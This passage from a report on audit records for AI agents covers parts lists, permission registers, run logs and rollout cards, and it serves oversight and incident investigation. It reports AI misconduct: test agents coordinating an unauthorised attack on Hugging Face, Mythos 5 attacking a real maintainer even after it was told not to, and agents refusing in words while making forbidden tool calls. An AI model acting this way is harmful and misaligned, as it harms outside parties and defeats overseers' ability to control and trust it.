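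In another scenario, a weather skill secretly read local files and sent them to an outside address. An SBOM could have listed the skill, but the graph also showed that the agent had called it and that data had left the computer.

The graph reconstructed the attack in all four scenarios. Li and colleagues based the scenarios on attacks reported in earlier work, but they combined and staged the attacks themselves and wrote the audit rules. They report no detection rate and no count of false alarms on ordinary work. They have promised to release the code if the paper is accepted. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the monitoring, which may not hold for agents that can edit their own harness. If the harness doesn't record memory access or messages between agents, the graph will omit them too.

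### What could have acted, and what did

The formats differ most in where their entries come from and how much they record about a run. (A further variant, AgentRiskBOM, is designed for scoping security risks.)

| Format | Source of entries | Evidence about a run | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOM | The operator's entries | None | Schema and validator, no generator |
| AgentFlow | Source code | None | Working generator for Python and five frameworks |
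| Semantic MCP-BOM | Tool servers' descriptions and settings | Optional record of tool calls | Working test framework |
| Agentic AIBOM | Installed and loaded packages | Packages the job loaded | Working system for statistical jobs |
| Agent-BOM | Settings, logs and added monitoring | Steps from input to action | OpenClaw plugin, code not yet released |

A static list would show that, when the payment left the invoice company's account at 15:20, the agent had model version 3, harness release 4 and a tool that could send money. This helps investigators rule out causes. If the money had left at noon, before the administrator added the bank-payment tool, the list would give them reason to check the clerk, another system or the list itself for errors. But the main agent and its sub-agent had the same model, harness and tools at 15:20. The list can't show which agent made the payment or why.

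A reader could answer both questions from an Agent-BOM if its monitoring worked, because it includes the run. But that makes it a structured run log, which depends just as much on what the harness records. It also contains more than is needed to find every system with a flawed image decoder, since that search needs only the static layer.

Keeping the parts list static and linking it to the runs is more practical. The company would save a new list whenever a component, prompt, permission or tool description changed, and include the list's hash in the harness's run-start and material-change records. When researchers reported the flaw in the image decoder, the company could find the affected lists, then the runs whose records contained their hashes, and search the logs of those runs for suspicious images.

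## Records of tools, credentials and permissions

Two companies could run identical copies of the invoice agent, but one might let it send €100 without approval and the other €100,000. The same mistake could then cost the second company a thousand times as much. A record of authority is organized by what an agent may read, change, spend or delegate, regardless of which model runs it.

### The case for filing by authority

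*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of operation–resource pairs it can cause its deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reading the ledger is one such pair, and sending money from the company's account is another. The 09:30 model update did not change this set. Adding the bank-payment tool at 13:00 enlarged it, although the model stayed the same.

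An agent's tools, credentials and permissions limit the harm it can do. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this should remain true as agents become more capable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, makes a similar argument using the example of a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. A different model might have resisted the attack, but narrower permissions would have made the payments impossible.

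An agent's authority limits how bad a failure could be but does not determine how likely one is. Nobody could have predicted GLM-5.3's jump in harmful behaviour in Codex from a list of permissions. The limit also holds only if the list is complete and enforced. Parkinson and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover credentials or channels missing from the declared deployment.

### AgentRiskBOM

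Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a machine-readable file of an agent's declared authority, which links to ordinary bills of materials instead of repeating them. Its main fields might look like this for the invoice agent at 15:20:

| Field | What it records | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | What the agent does without a person | Checks invoices and makes small payments |
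| Tool permissions | Each tool's source, permissions, side effects and risk tier | Reads mail and ledger, drafts transfers, sends money |
| Memory | What the agent keeps, how sensitive it is and for how long | Notes on earlier invoices; retention unknown |
| Credential scope | What each credential permits, and its storage and rotation | One bank credential, shared with the sub-agent |
| Approval gates | Which actions wait for a person | Payments over €1,000 |
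| Audit signals | Which logs exist, their retention and protection | Tool calls; protection unknown |
| Communication between agents | Delegation, shared memory and how identity passes on | May start sub-agents with the same permissions |
| External actions | Effects on outside systems and people | Payments to suppliers |

A company can mark a field as unknown, and it doesn't have to disclose its prompts or credentials.

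Dutta and Moharir completed the AgentRiskBOM file for 13 open-source agents and compared the format with three older kinds of bill of materials on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, and the others scored between 1 and 2. The gap mostly reflects the choice of capabilities, since all three older formats scored zero on 13 of the 16. They also found that AgentRiskBOM has the fields to reveal 100% of the relevant risk categories, against 10.5% for an ordinary software list. This result needs similar caution because they chose both the format's fields and the fields that each risk required.

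They then made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison software found and correctly classified all 33. This is useful for reviewing a new release, but it is the expected result of comparing two structured files. The software would miss a new permission if an administrator gave it to the agent without updating the file.

The format also produces a risk score out of 100. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71, because of its autonomy, its powerful tools and its access to internal data. When Dutta and Moharir rescored the agents with a different formula, the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same risk label only 46% of the time. The scores are therefore better for deciding which agent to review first than for setting a pass mark.

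The most worrying result is the low scores for auditability, which covers logging, log retention, protection against tampering and similar features. Coding agents did best, averaging only 34.6 out of 100, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0. A company that installs one of these agents could add its own logging, but it would first have to notice that the agent's logging is inadequate.

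### Policy Cards

An entry such as "payments over €1,000 need approval" is too coarse for a bank, which also cares who the payee is and whether the request looks fraudulent. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file of detailed rules that software can apply to each action. Every rule has five parts:

(subject, action, resource, condition, effect)

The effect is to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. A separate section lists the agent's obligations, such as recording a customer's consent. Any exception needs a named approver, a justification and an expiry date.

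One of the sample cards is for a payments agent at a British bank. Its main rules are roughly as follows:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, trusted device, no sanctions match, at most £2,000, and a payee the customer has paid before |
| Escalate | Risk score of 0.70 or more, a new payee and at least £1,000, an untrusted device, a location mismatch, or a possible sanctions match |
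| Deny | Failed identity check, sanctions match, suspected mule account, or signs of tampering |

For each decision, the system logs the rule it applied, the amount, the results of the checks and any escalation reference, and keeps these records for 90 days. During that time, an auditor could find out which rule allowed a particular payment.

Writing complete rules is difficult. A low-risk payment of £2,500 to a familiar payee meets none of these three conditions, and a £50 payment with a location mismatch can meet both "allow" and "escalate". The published rules are a selection, so the full card may deal with these cases. But the validator that Mavračić describes checks formats, dates and required evidence, not whether the rules cover every case or contradict each other.

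Mavračić would let either a software gateway or the agent itself apply the rules. A gateway is much safer, because a model can ignore a rule that it only reads. Mavračić provides sample cards for banking, medical triage and defence, but no results from a working deployment.

### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

Neither format gives much space to why the company trusted the agent with the money. The World Economic Forum includes this in its deployment-level Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which has seven sections:

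- **A:** the agent's purpose and the limits of its role
- **B:** the workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions
- **C:** permitted, conditional and prohibited actions
- **D:** the technical controls that enforce those limits
- **E:** the test evidence needed for release, and for any increase in authority
- **F:** monitoring, incidents and the change log
- **G:** approvals, review dates and the events that require a new approval

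Section C includes a register of consequential events. For each, the company records why the action matters, whether it can be reversed, who must approve it and where to escalate a problem. Section D is complete only when every limit in section C has a technical enforcement point. A €1,000 limit in the payment service would qualify, but a sentence in the prompt telling the invoice agent not to exceed that amount probably would not.

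The Forum also has a rule for delegation. A sub-agent may do only what both it and the agent that started it have permission to do:

usable authority = sub-agent's permissions ∩ parent's permissions

If a sub-agent has permission to read the ledger and send payments, but its parent may only read the ledger and mail, the sub-agent is limited to reading the ledger. This stops an agent from gaining permissions by delegating.

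The profile is the best of the three for the finance director because it puts the permissions, the evidence and the approvers' names in one place. It also takes the most work, although the Forum would let companies write less for low-risk uses. The Forum developed it through workshops and interviews and has not reported testing whether it prevents failures. The profile is currently meant mainly for people to read, but a company could write section C as a Policy Card so that software could enforce it.

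### Two approvals and one unreviewed action

Suppose the company approved the ledger tool in March. The reviewer saw little risk beyond confidentiality, because the agent could only read the ledger. The finance director now approves the bank-payment tool, assuming that somebody checks whether each payment is due.

Until 13:00 that was true, because the agent looked up the debt and the clerk sent the money. From then on, the agent could both decide that the company owed money and pay it, for payments up to €1,000. Nobody reviewed that combination, although each permission had been approved. If a fraudster emails an invoice that quotes a genuine order number, the agent can find the order in the ledger, take it as confirmation and pay the fraudster. The €1,000 limit also doesn't cap the total, so the sub-agent could pay out up to 40 × €1,000 = €40,000 on its forty old invoices without the clerk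 seeing any of the payments.

Accountants have long used separation of duties, in which one person authorises a payment and another makes it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a similar distinction in computer science between the rights someone holds now and those they could acquire through a series of permitted steps. The rights they could acquire are harder to work out.

Some experimental evidence supports treating combinations as the harder problem. *ToolGuardian* (2026) is a system that checks agents' tool calls against rules. When its rules about how data could flow from one tool to another were removed in tests, it still judged single calls correctly but failed on harmful combinations. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined authority as one of two main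 unresolved gaps.

A company could review every combination by hand, but ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Labelling each tool is easier. Parkinson and colleagues use three labels, for untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. No session may hold all three. They also make each new permission more expensive as the agent gets closer to the forbidden combination, by multiplying its cost by

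s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent would then hold. With one label, s = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request.

At eight in the morning, the invoice agent has two labels because it reads emails from strangers and a confidential ledger. This assumes that drafts only a clerk can send don't count as changes. The bank-payment tool would add the third label, so the system would block the tool. The company would then have to keep the clerk involved or divide the work between one agent that reads and another that pays. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating roles in this way. Dividing the work achieves little, however, if the paying agent acts on whatever the reading agent sends without checking it.

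Taking away ledger access just before a payment wouldn't help, because the model may still have the ledger's contents in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep a label attached until the session ends and the system discards the context. Checking this rule requires a record of every permission the agent has held since the session began, not just its current ones. They propose this scheme but leave open how well it would work in practice.

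This favours filing all of a deployment's permissions as one entry. With separate entries for the ledger and the bank, each approver could make a reasonable decision and still miss the problem. Someone re-approving the full authorisation profile at 13:00 would at least have had both permissions in front of them.

### Granted and used authority

A register of permissions usually lists what an agent may do, which can be far more than it ever does. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions. In another of their examples, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access.

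The record should include both the authority an agent has been granted and the authority it uses. Granted authority shows the worst case. Used authority, which has to come from logs, suggests which permissions the company could remove. Without this comparison, unused permissions tend to build up. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tool connections, describes tools that request more access for new features and keep it after those features are removed.

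But an agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that the agent needed it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. A log of tool use by an agent running on one of those six models would make some excessive permissions look essential.

An approval requirement can also look stronger in the register than it is. Users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, according to the same paper. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a controlled study of 113 people without a software background. In most cases where an agent overstepped, the participant had approved the action. Letting people write their own rules in advance gave weaker protection, partly because they mostly chose "ask me",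 which led to the same prompts.

### Borrowed accounts and temporary permissions

An agent may have its own account or act through a user's. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the clerk, the bank's records will list the clerk as the sender of the money. The company's register may list the agent's permission correctly, but an outsider can't use it to tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. When the agent acts for someone, the record must also identify that person.

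Standards for this are at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to link an agent's identity to a human's, and how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the replies and is still inviting comments, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

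A register can easily miss temporary permissions. Suppose the invoice agent requests read access to the supplier contracts folder at 14:10, and the clerk clicks "allow for this session". The permission expires when the session ends at 16:00. An administrator who checks the register the next morning finds the same entries as before, although the agent had access to confidential contracts for almost two hours.

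In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, the service that issues credentials grants each extra permission for a limited time and records it in a log that nobody can edit, so the entry would remain after the session ended. The Directorate similarly wants an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants whenever an agent delegates. If the clerk's click only changes a setting inside the harness, no credential service is involved, so the harness would have to log the permission as a material change.

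## Logs of tasks and runs

The run log includes the clerk's click on "allow for this session" if the harness records it. Unlike a permission register, the log can show the steps that led to a payment. How much it shows depends on which steps the harness records, whether it keeps their text, and how long the company stores the log.

### How the entries nest

Many companies log their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that lets different monitoring tools read the same records. Its basic entry is the span, which records when one operation began and ended and which operation started it (its parent). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for agent operations. The most important are invoke_agent for running an agent, chat for a call to the model, and execute_tool for a tool call.

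At 15:00, when the main invoice agent starts its sub-agent, the log might begin like this:

| Entry | Parent | Start | Operation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 15:00:00 | invoke_agent | The main agent starts work |
| B | A | 15:00:01 | chat | The model decides to delegate forty old invoices |
| C | A | 15:00:06 | invoke_agent | The sub-agent starts |
| D | C | 15:00:07 | chat | The model asks for the order behind the first invoice |
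| E | C | 15:00:12 | execute_tool | The harness looks up the order in the ledger |

To find out which agent looked up the order, an investigator follows the parents from E to C, the sub-agent, and then to A, the main agent. The investigator can't tell the two agents apart from the bank's own records.

The method works only if every harness records the parents in the same way. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the open-source website software Drupal, reports that Drupal's AI modules marked the link between an agent and its sub-agents with undocumented labels, so every tool that displayed the logs had to reconstruct the grouping separately. One update introduced a new label that none of the existing tools could read.

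The OpenTelemetry standard also has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered. This matters for models such as Fable 5, where a safeguard can pass a request to an Opus model. But the standard only recommends the field for the answering model, so a harness can leave it out and still comply.

The lack of information about authority is a bigger gap. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, points out that a developer can tell which software ran from the agent's name, identifier and version, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and within what limits. The invoice company would have to add a reference to its permission record in each run log.

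The agent conventions still have the status "Development", and they change often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in all five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and 1.41 added an operation for workflows. A search for the provider field's new name would miss older logs unless each log records which release it follows and the search covers both names.

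### Filing by task or by run

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier €640 and crashes before marking the invoice as paid. An hour later, the harness retries the task and the agent pays the €640 again. Each run log contains a single payment for a genuine invoice, so neither looks wrong. Grouping the two runs under one task would make the double payment obvious.

Filing by task can also hide failures. If the agent handles 100 invoices and needs a second attempt for 25 of them, it completes 100% of its tasks but only 100 of 125 runs, or 80%. The finance director may care mostly about the tasks, but an engineer checking whether yesterday's update made the agent less reliable needs a record of each run.

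A task entry can't replace the run entries, because the configuration may change between attempts. If the first attempt was at 12:30 and the second at 13:30, only the second had the bank-payment tool. The company should therefore keep one log per run and put a task identifier in each log.

OpenTelemetry's agent conventions have no field for the task. The closest is the conversation identifier, which Honeycomb, a monitoring company, uses to group all the agent activity in one conversation. But a conversation might cover ten invoices, and a second attempt at one invoice might start a new conversation. For the invoice agent, the supplier's name and invoice number together would work better as a task identifier.

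### Rollout cards

Researchers who test agents usually publish a score and discard the runs behind it. *Rollout Cards* proposes that they publish the runs too ("rollout" is a common research term for a run). A card has four main parts:

- **The run record** holds the task, the environment, the agent's actions, the files it produced, the timing and the final status, including any failure.
- **The view** is the part of that record that a particular analysis reads, such as the final answers.
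- **The reporting rule** is the procedure that turns the view into a score.
- **The drops manifest** lists what the analysis left out, such as excluded runs and unread fields.

Suppose the invoice company tests its agent on 100 invoices. The agent handles 80 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and 10 runs crash because the ledger is offline. The score is 80% if the company counts crashes as failures and 89% (80/90) if it excludes them. Either rule is defensible, and a reader with the drops manifest could calculate both figures.

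Few readers can do this now. The researchers examined 50 popular repositories of software for testing and training agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They classified 51 entries because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries the software dropped failures without a visible count, in 11 it included them in the score, and in 9 it logged them elsewhere.

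They also found 37 cases in which two pieces of software would report different results for the same evidence. In one case that directly concerns logs, OpenTelemetry includes cached text in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic counts it separately, so their totals for the same request can differ by a factor of two.

To measure the effect on published results, the researchers took saved outputs from earlier tests and changed only the reporting rule.

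| Test | What they changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and GPQA | How the software runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp | Whether a fixed rule or a language model judges the answer | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing solution counts as a failure | One agent's lead over another falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench | Whether to check the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
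| MLE-Bench | Whether success means beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 points, from 34.2% to 13.3% |

The MLE-Bench result is the largest but the least surprising, because winning gold is harder than beating the median. The τ-bench result is more worrying, because switching between two reasonable rules for deciding whether a customer-service agent did its job reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

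The comparison between two agents on SWE-bench Verified depends on how missing runs are counted. Both agents used the same version of GPT-4o on 500 tasks, but the first submitted nothing on 50 tasks and the second on 4. Excluding those tasks means dividing by 450 for the first agent and 496 for the second, which favors the first.

Saved runs also let people check for problems that nobody was looking for at the time. In one public dataset, 4,855 responses counted as safe because the agent refused a harmful request or avoided harmful content in its text. The researchers found forbidden tool calls in 1,002 of them, or 20.6%, and in 997 of those the agent had visibly refused. An invoice agent could tell the clerk that it won't pay a suspicious bill while sending the money, and the payment wouldn't show up if the company saved only the agent's replies.

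Another dataset covers software agents working in teams. The median failed run had 48 spans, and the median successful run had 10. Span counts might help a company decide which runs to review, though harder tasks could cause both the extra work and the failures.

The researchers chose these datasets because they contained enough detail for new analyses, so the results don't show how often old runs would be useful. Most public releases contain only final outputs. Even with a rollout card, a researcher can still publish only the most flattering runs.

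### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI tested how well run logs work when many agents act together. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack.

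Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour, using a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single run. Two of the investigators were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the research group Redwood Research.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 transcripts and then another 200 or so, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues worked out that these runs accounted for only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every run from the incident period that had used the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set.

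A search for signs of an attack finds runs that already look suspicious. It can easily miss an agent that shared a useful file or passed on a request without attacking anything itself. Searching by shared resource works better for finding such agents, but investigators have to know that the resource existed.

### Matching messages to runs

The board didn't reliably record who wrote each message. Agents named themselves, often after their tasks, so two agents with the same task had very similar names. Wijk and colleagues initially thought that one of these names referred to a phase of a project. To identify an author with confidence, they had to find the action in a transcript where the agent wrote the message.

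They used this method to check how complete their transcripts were:

1. They drew a random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files.
2. An AI system searched all the transcripts for the action that had written each message.
3. If it failed, it tried again with other clues, such as the agent's name and the subject of the message.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it. One message had no identifiable author. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but recorded only a little over 90% of that activity.

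Those estimates are plausible, but a sample of 100 leaves room for error. With 99 authors found, a 95% confidence interval for the true share goes down to about 94.6%, and with 93 actions found, it goes down to about 86%. The test also covered only agents that wrote messages, so it couldn't detect missing transcripts from agents that read the board without posting.

The invoice company could run the same check on its own logs by taking 100 payments from the bank statement and looking for the tool call behind each one. Any payment without a matching call would suggest that the logs are incomplete or that the payment was sent by someone or something other than the agent.

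### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, it was hard to tell whether an agent had acted before or after another agent's message.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that the transcript's entries were evenly spaced:

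estimated time = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

t₁ and t₂ are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of those steps the agent had taken. If an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again 40 steps later at 14:10, the tenth step after 14:00 would fall at about 14:02:30.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times and estimated them from the others, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test makes the method look more accurate than it is. They warn that some estimates near the start or end of a run could be off by hours.

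This is accurate enough to reconstruct an attack that lasted several days, but not to tell which of two agents acted first if their actions were ten seconds apart. A harness could avoid the problem by recording the time of every action, as OpenTelemetry's spans do.

### The group of runs as a unit

No single transcript showed the agents' joint activity. Each contained one agent's reasoning and actions, and whatever that agent had read on the board. If the agent followed another agent's request, its transcript showed the request but not why the other agent had made it or how many agents had received similar ones.

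One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work from this agent, directly or through others. When they had only their first 285 or so transcripts, they remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. The larger set of transcripts let them match the writers of important messages with their readers and work out how the large projects had developed.

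The message board wasn't enough without the transcripts either. Its messages were short and full of private abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues found them hard to understand without knowing what the writer and reader were doing. Some of the logs also did not accurately record what happened in places, so the investigators could not trust every entry.

For joint activity, the natural unit of record is therefore a group of runs, but the group can be defined in several ways. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The right group depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know how common the behaviour was needs the largest group, including the agents that never found the board.

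In an ordinary deployment, the harness usually tracks which agents it has started, so it can group a parent with its sub-agents in advance. The agents at OpenAI had no such link, because nobody had intended them to work together. According to OpenAI, many runs also shared one credential for its internal software repository, so a record of that credential's use would not show which run had used it.

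Shared details were more useful than run identifiers for connecting the records of different organisations, since OpenAI and Hugging Face would not have recognised each other's identifiers. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after detecting an attack. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI was investigating. These matches helped establish that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

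The invoice company could face a small version of this problem without any attack. Suppose a run in March saves a note that one supplier's invoices never need checking, and a run in April reads the note and pays a false invoice. The March log contains no payment, and the April log doesn't show where the note came from. To connect the two runs, the company needs a memory store log that identifies the run behind every read and write. It should keep similar logs for other resources its agents share, such as folders and mailboxes.

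### Replaying a saved run

An ordinary log records only what happened, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done with different information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a saved run to investigate this after an incident in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack a real open-source software project and its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs from the tests and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them.

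During the run, Mythos 5 had stated that the maintainer was a simulated person. A reader of the log might conclude that the attack was an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the attack:

1. They produced a summary of the run up to that point. Agents on long tasks already work from such summaries, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text.
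2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing realistic replies to its tool calls. Nothing it did could reach the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

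Correcting the information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a mistaken belief is a poor explanation for the attack. The model's reasoning text alone would have suggested that a mistaken belief did explain it. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

The replays also suggest that searching logs for reasoning about harm is an unreliable way to find harmful runs. Models explicitly considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of their runs with an attack, depending on the model. Such a search would therefore have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

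A replay is an approximation, because the models worked from an edited summary and made-up tool replies. A model that notices this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often.

A replay also needs the original model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the activity at OpenAI, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A company that buys its model from a provider has a similar problem once the provider retires the model. It can keep the log, the instructions and the harness, but it can replay runs only while the model is still available.

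### Volume

Long runs can produce too much text for a reviewer to read in full. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it, or 81 eight-hour days. Their software puts events, sub-agents and token use on one timeline. A language model adds labels, which a reviewer can trace back to the original turns.

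Wijk and colleagues also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read their transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Linking each conclusion to the original log entries would make such errors easier to catch, but someone would still have to check those entries.

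Searching many short runs raises a different problem, because the search can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

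Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic had found the fourth case because it had to assemble a complete set of runs for someone else, which is a good reason to check the list of runs before searching their contents.

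### Privacy and retention

A detailed log of the invoice agent would contain suppliers' names, addresses and bank details, and anything else people put in their emails. OpenTelemetry leaves out the system instructions and the messages to the model unless a company chooses to include them. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, says this is because prompts and responses routinely contain personal information.

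With the default settings, an investigator could see that the agent called the model and then the payment tool, but not the email that led it to pay or the instructions it was following. The log would help establish the order of events, but it would be nearly useless for finding out why they happened.

A company can keep the full record of each run and show different readers different amounts of it. *Rollout Cards* distinguishes five levels of release: the full record, a redacted one, one with restricted access, a derived view, and a description without the record. The invoice company could let its managers see the outline of each run, give auditors a version with the bank details removed, and open the full text only for an investigation.

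However, redaction can remove evidence that an auditor needs. If a fraudster changes one digit of a supplier's account number, replacing every account number in the log with "REDACTED" hides the fraud. Replacing each number with its own consistent code would let an auditor see that the account had changed without learning either number.

The retention period should depend on how long problems take to surface. The Policy Card for a British bank, described earlier, sets a 90-day retention period for payment records. Anthropic found its January case in August, at least six months after the run, so under a 90-day limit the transcript would have been deleted before anyone looked for it. A supplier that reconciles its accounts once a year might report a missing payment even later.

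Keeping every log for years would be expensive and would increase the damage from a leak. A reasonable compromise is to store the outline for several years and the full text for a shorter time. The outline should include the run and task identifiers, times, tool calls, approvals and the hash of the configuration. The company would suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a problem, and would need to preserve the full text of related runs too, such as the one that saved the misleading note in March.

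Some customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the model's provider agrees not to store their prompts or the model's replies. This protects confidential data, but the provider can't search those runs when it discovers a flaw in the model. Any remaining copy is in the customer's harness logs. If the harness leaves out the messages by default, nobody will have the text that led to a disputed payment. A company should check its own logging before signing such a contract.

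### Access for outside assessors

Most of these logs never leave the company that made them, so an outsider's conclusions depend on which runs the company provides. The investigation at OpenAI suggests what an assessor needs. Wijk and colleagues could trust their final set of transcripts much more than their first because they knew the search rule that had produced it and could check its completeness against the message board. They also had the models' unedited reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

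Wijk and colleagues had less freedom in what they could publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company. They state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but it is better evidence than a similar statement from OpenAI would be.

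A few researchers at both UK AISI and Anthropic could read the original Mythos 5 transcripts, and a larger group worked with redacted copies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is a separate analysis of the same incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Having several teams read the same runs is a useful safeguard when conclusions depend so much on interpretation.

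Developers have begun to make longer-term arrangements with outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Employee-level access makes it easier for an assessor to notice missing runs, because the assessor doesn't have to rely entirely on runs the company selected.

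These agreements are with the model developers. An auditor of the invoice company would need access to the company's own logs, and perhaps those of its harness supplier and bank. The company should agree on that access when it signs contracts with them, because a supplier has little reason to hand over its logs after a payment has gone wrong.

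## Identifying an instance as it changes

A run log covers one execution, but the invoice agent may work for years under the same name. To find all its runs, the company needs an identifier for the instance. The agent's model, memory and instructions may all change over those years, so the company also needs a rule for deciding when the agent has become a different instance.

### Identifiers for instances

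Names that agents choose for themselves are unreliable, as the investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI found when they tried to match messages to runs. In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues want an identifier with two parts:

system identifier : instance identifier

The first part of the identifier is the same for every instance of a system, and the second part is unique to each instance. The invoice agent's identifier might be "payables-2:0417" at eight in the morning. Like an aircraft's tail number, the identifier belongs to one instance, but readers can also use it to find information about others of the same type.

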